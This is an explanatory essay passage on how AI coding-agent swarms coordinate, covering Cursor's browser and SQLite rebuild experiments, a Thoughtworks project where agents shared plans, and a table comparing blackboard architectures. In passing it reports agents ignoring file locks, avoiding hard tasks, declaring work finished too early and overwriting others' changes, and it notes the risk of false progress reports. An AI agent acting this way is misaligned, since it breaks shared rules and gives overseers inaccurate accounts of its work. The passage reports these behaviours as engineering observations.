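In Cursor's first design, all agents had the same role and shared one file as a workspace, which they used to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, which prevents lost updates if every agent follows the rule. But agents held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without a lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

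Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, as in S-Bus. This was more reliable, and the file could show who was working on what, but the agents now avoided difficult work. They made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the larger parts of the browser.

Cursor next gave agents separate roles. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several versions of this design. In an early version, a planner wrote a plan, an executor distributed the work, and a judge decided whether to continue, but the system had to wait for its slowest worker. A later version gave one agent nearly all the planning and supervision. This overwhelmed the agent, which began to stop at random and declare the work finished too early.

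In the final version, a main planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to other planners, which can divide them again. Workers each complete one task on their own copy of the code and don't communicate directly with each other. When they finish, they send their planner a report that includes findings, concerns and departures from the plan, so the planner learns of problems that are not visible in the code alone. Other workers learn of a finding only if a planner passes it on or it is visible in the code.

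Lin also describes two changes that reduced checking. Cursor removed an "integrator" agent that controlled the quality of all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could stop the entire project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor accepted a low, steady rate of errors and suggests a final clean-up before release. This approach depends on errors being easy to find later, which they usually are if the code fails to compile.

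The agents ran for about a week, committed code up to 1,000 times per hour and wrote more than a million lines. The result was a working demonstration that Cursor did not intend for outside use.

### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor later rebuilt much of this system and tested it on another project. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the agents received the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database, and had to write the database from scratch without internet access. Cursor did not tell them that it would grade their work with millions of test queries.

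Cursor ran the old and new systems with the same models and the same time limit. After four hours, the new system's databases answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old system's. All the new versions eventually reached 100%. The difference in coordination was greatest with the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Paused within two hours | Four hours |
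| Conflicts between changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old system made commits about 70 times as fast as the new one, but many of its agents were duplicating or undoing each other's work, so a high number of commits was not a sign of progress.

Several of the changes made shared decisions explicit. Planners now record design decisions in documents that all of them can read. Code that depends on a decision refers to its document, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. If two planners make contradictory decisions, another agent merges the documents, and the references link the affected code to the resolution.

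An agent may also change central code, even if this breaks other parts, as long as it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile. The agents responsible for that code see the error, read the comment and update their work. This is close to the truth maintenance systems described earlier, with the compiler finding what depends on the change.

Cursor also introduced a neutral agent to resolve conflicts between changes, because workers tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. However, a model may not resolve the same conflict consistently. In Khan's experiments, when a model merged the same two conflicting texts twice, the wording differed considerably in two-thirds of 45 cases, though different wording does not always mean a different decision.

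Finally, the agents maintain a "Field Guide", a folder of lessons whose index each agent receives at the start. A limit on its length forces them to choose what is worth keeping. Cursor calls the early results promising but did not test the guide or the design documents separately. The new system also had different prompts, more reviewing and its own version control software, so the experiment shows that the changes helped as a whole, but not how much each contributed.

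### A blackboard by accident

In September 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks described a smaller project in which agents began to coordinate through their plans without being told to. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) reports that ten engineers in Barcelona directed many agents to build a system for handling airline disruptions. Such a system helps decide which flights to cancel and which planes to swap when an aircraft breaks down or a crew member falls ill.

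All the agents worked in one repository from a specification with numbered sections. They wrote plans linked to those sections, saved them in the repository, and marked their progress in them. The engineers told the agents to commit and exchange changes continually so that errors would appear early. This also meant that every agent regularly received the others' latest plans.

One agent was building a search for possible recovery plans, and another was building the evaluator to check whether each plan was valid. The search needed the evaluator, and both agents had noted in their own plans where the two would connect. When one agent marked a line as in progress, the other left it alone. Once that line was finished, the other agent could go ahead, using notes on how the work had been done.

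The engineers then began using this behaviour deliberately. For example, they told the agent working on the evaluator to watch the repository for a cost model that someone else was building and to integrate it when it arrived, which the agent did.

But the constant commits overloaded the automatic system that builds and tests the code, so the engineers switched to uploading larger, more complete changes, and the agents stopped getting frequent progress updates. Edwards-Alexander concludes that agents should have a shared workspace separate from the code repository, where a plan can change every minute without triggering a full round of tests.

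As an exercise, the team completed the system for a simulated airline in four days. Nobody compared the result with that of agents that couldn't see each other's plans, so the time saved by sharing plans is unknown. Edwards-Alexander also doubts that the same behaviour could be reliably reproduced, since it emerged from a combination of decisions made for other reasons.

### The four questions

| Question | Hearsay-II | LbMAS | C compiler | Cursor's SQLite project |
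|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system store a claim apart from its message? | Yes. Each hypothesis is a record. | No. The blackboard holds messages. | Partly. Agents keep progress files and sometimes lists of failed approaches. | Partly. Design decisions have their own documents. |
| Does the claim have a status? | Yes. It has a credibility rating. | No. Agents judge it from the messages. | Partly. Tests pass or fail, but notes have no fixed status. | Partly. Code compiles or fails, but the account describes no set of statuses for decisions. |
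| Does the record link the claim to its evidence? | Yes. It links to supporting hypotheses. | No. | Partly. Tests show what works, but reasons appear only if an agent writes them down. | Partly. Code links to the decision it follows, but a decision need not link to evidence. |
| Do those who rely on the claim learn when it changes? | Yes. A change can trigger the specialists it concerns. | Partly. Agents read the whole public blackboard when they next act. | Partly. Agents receive changes when they merge, and failed tests reveal some problems. | Yes for much of the code, because outdated code fails to compile. |

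### Why code suits this method better than research

In a coding project, a program can often check whether a task is finished. An agent can run the tests instead of trusting a colleague's report that a function works. The compiler can find code that no longer fits a changed design, and Git can find two edits to the same lines. These tools limit the damage from a false progress note.

Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem, and spent most of the effort on tests and other feedback. Even good tests can miss serious design faults. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both of Cursor's systems eventually answered every SQLite query correctly, so a record of test results would have shown no difference between them, but the old system needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

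Research conclusions rarely have such tests. Suppose one agent on the website team writes in `memory.md` that the team has ruled out a leak, and another writes in `summary.md` that a leak is the most likely cause. Git would accept both, because it compares lines of text and the notes are in different files. No compiler would flag recommendations based on the wrong note. An agent or a person has to notice the contradiction and weigh the evidence.

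Some conclusions are easier to check if the team stores the test as well as its result. The website team could save its load test as a script that fails if memory use rises steadily over two hours, and run it again after every release. If a new version introduced a leak, the failure would alert the team even if a leak was still marked "refuted" in an old note. The team would still have to decide how much a passing test rules out.
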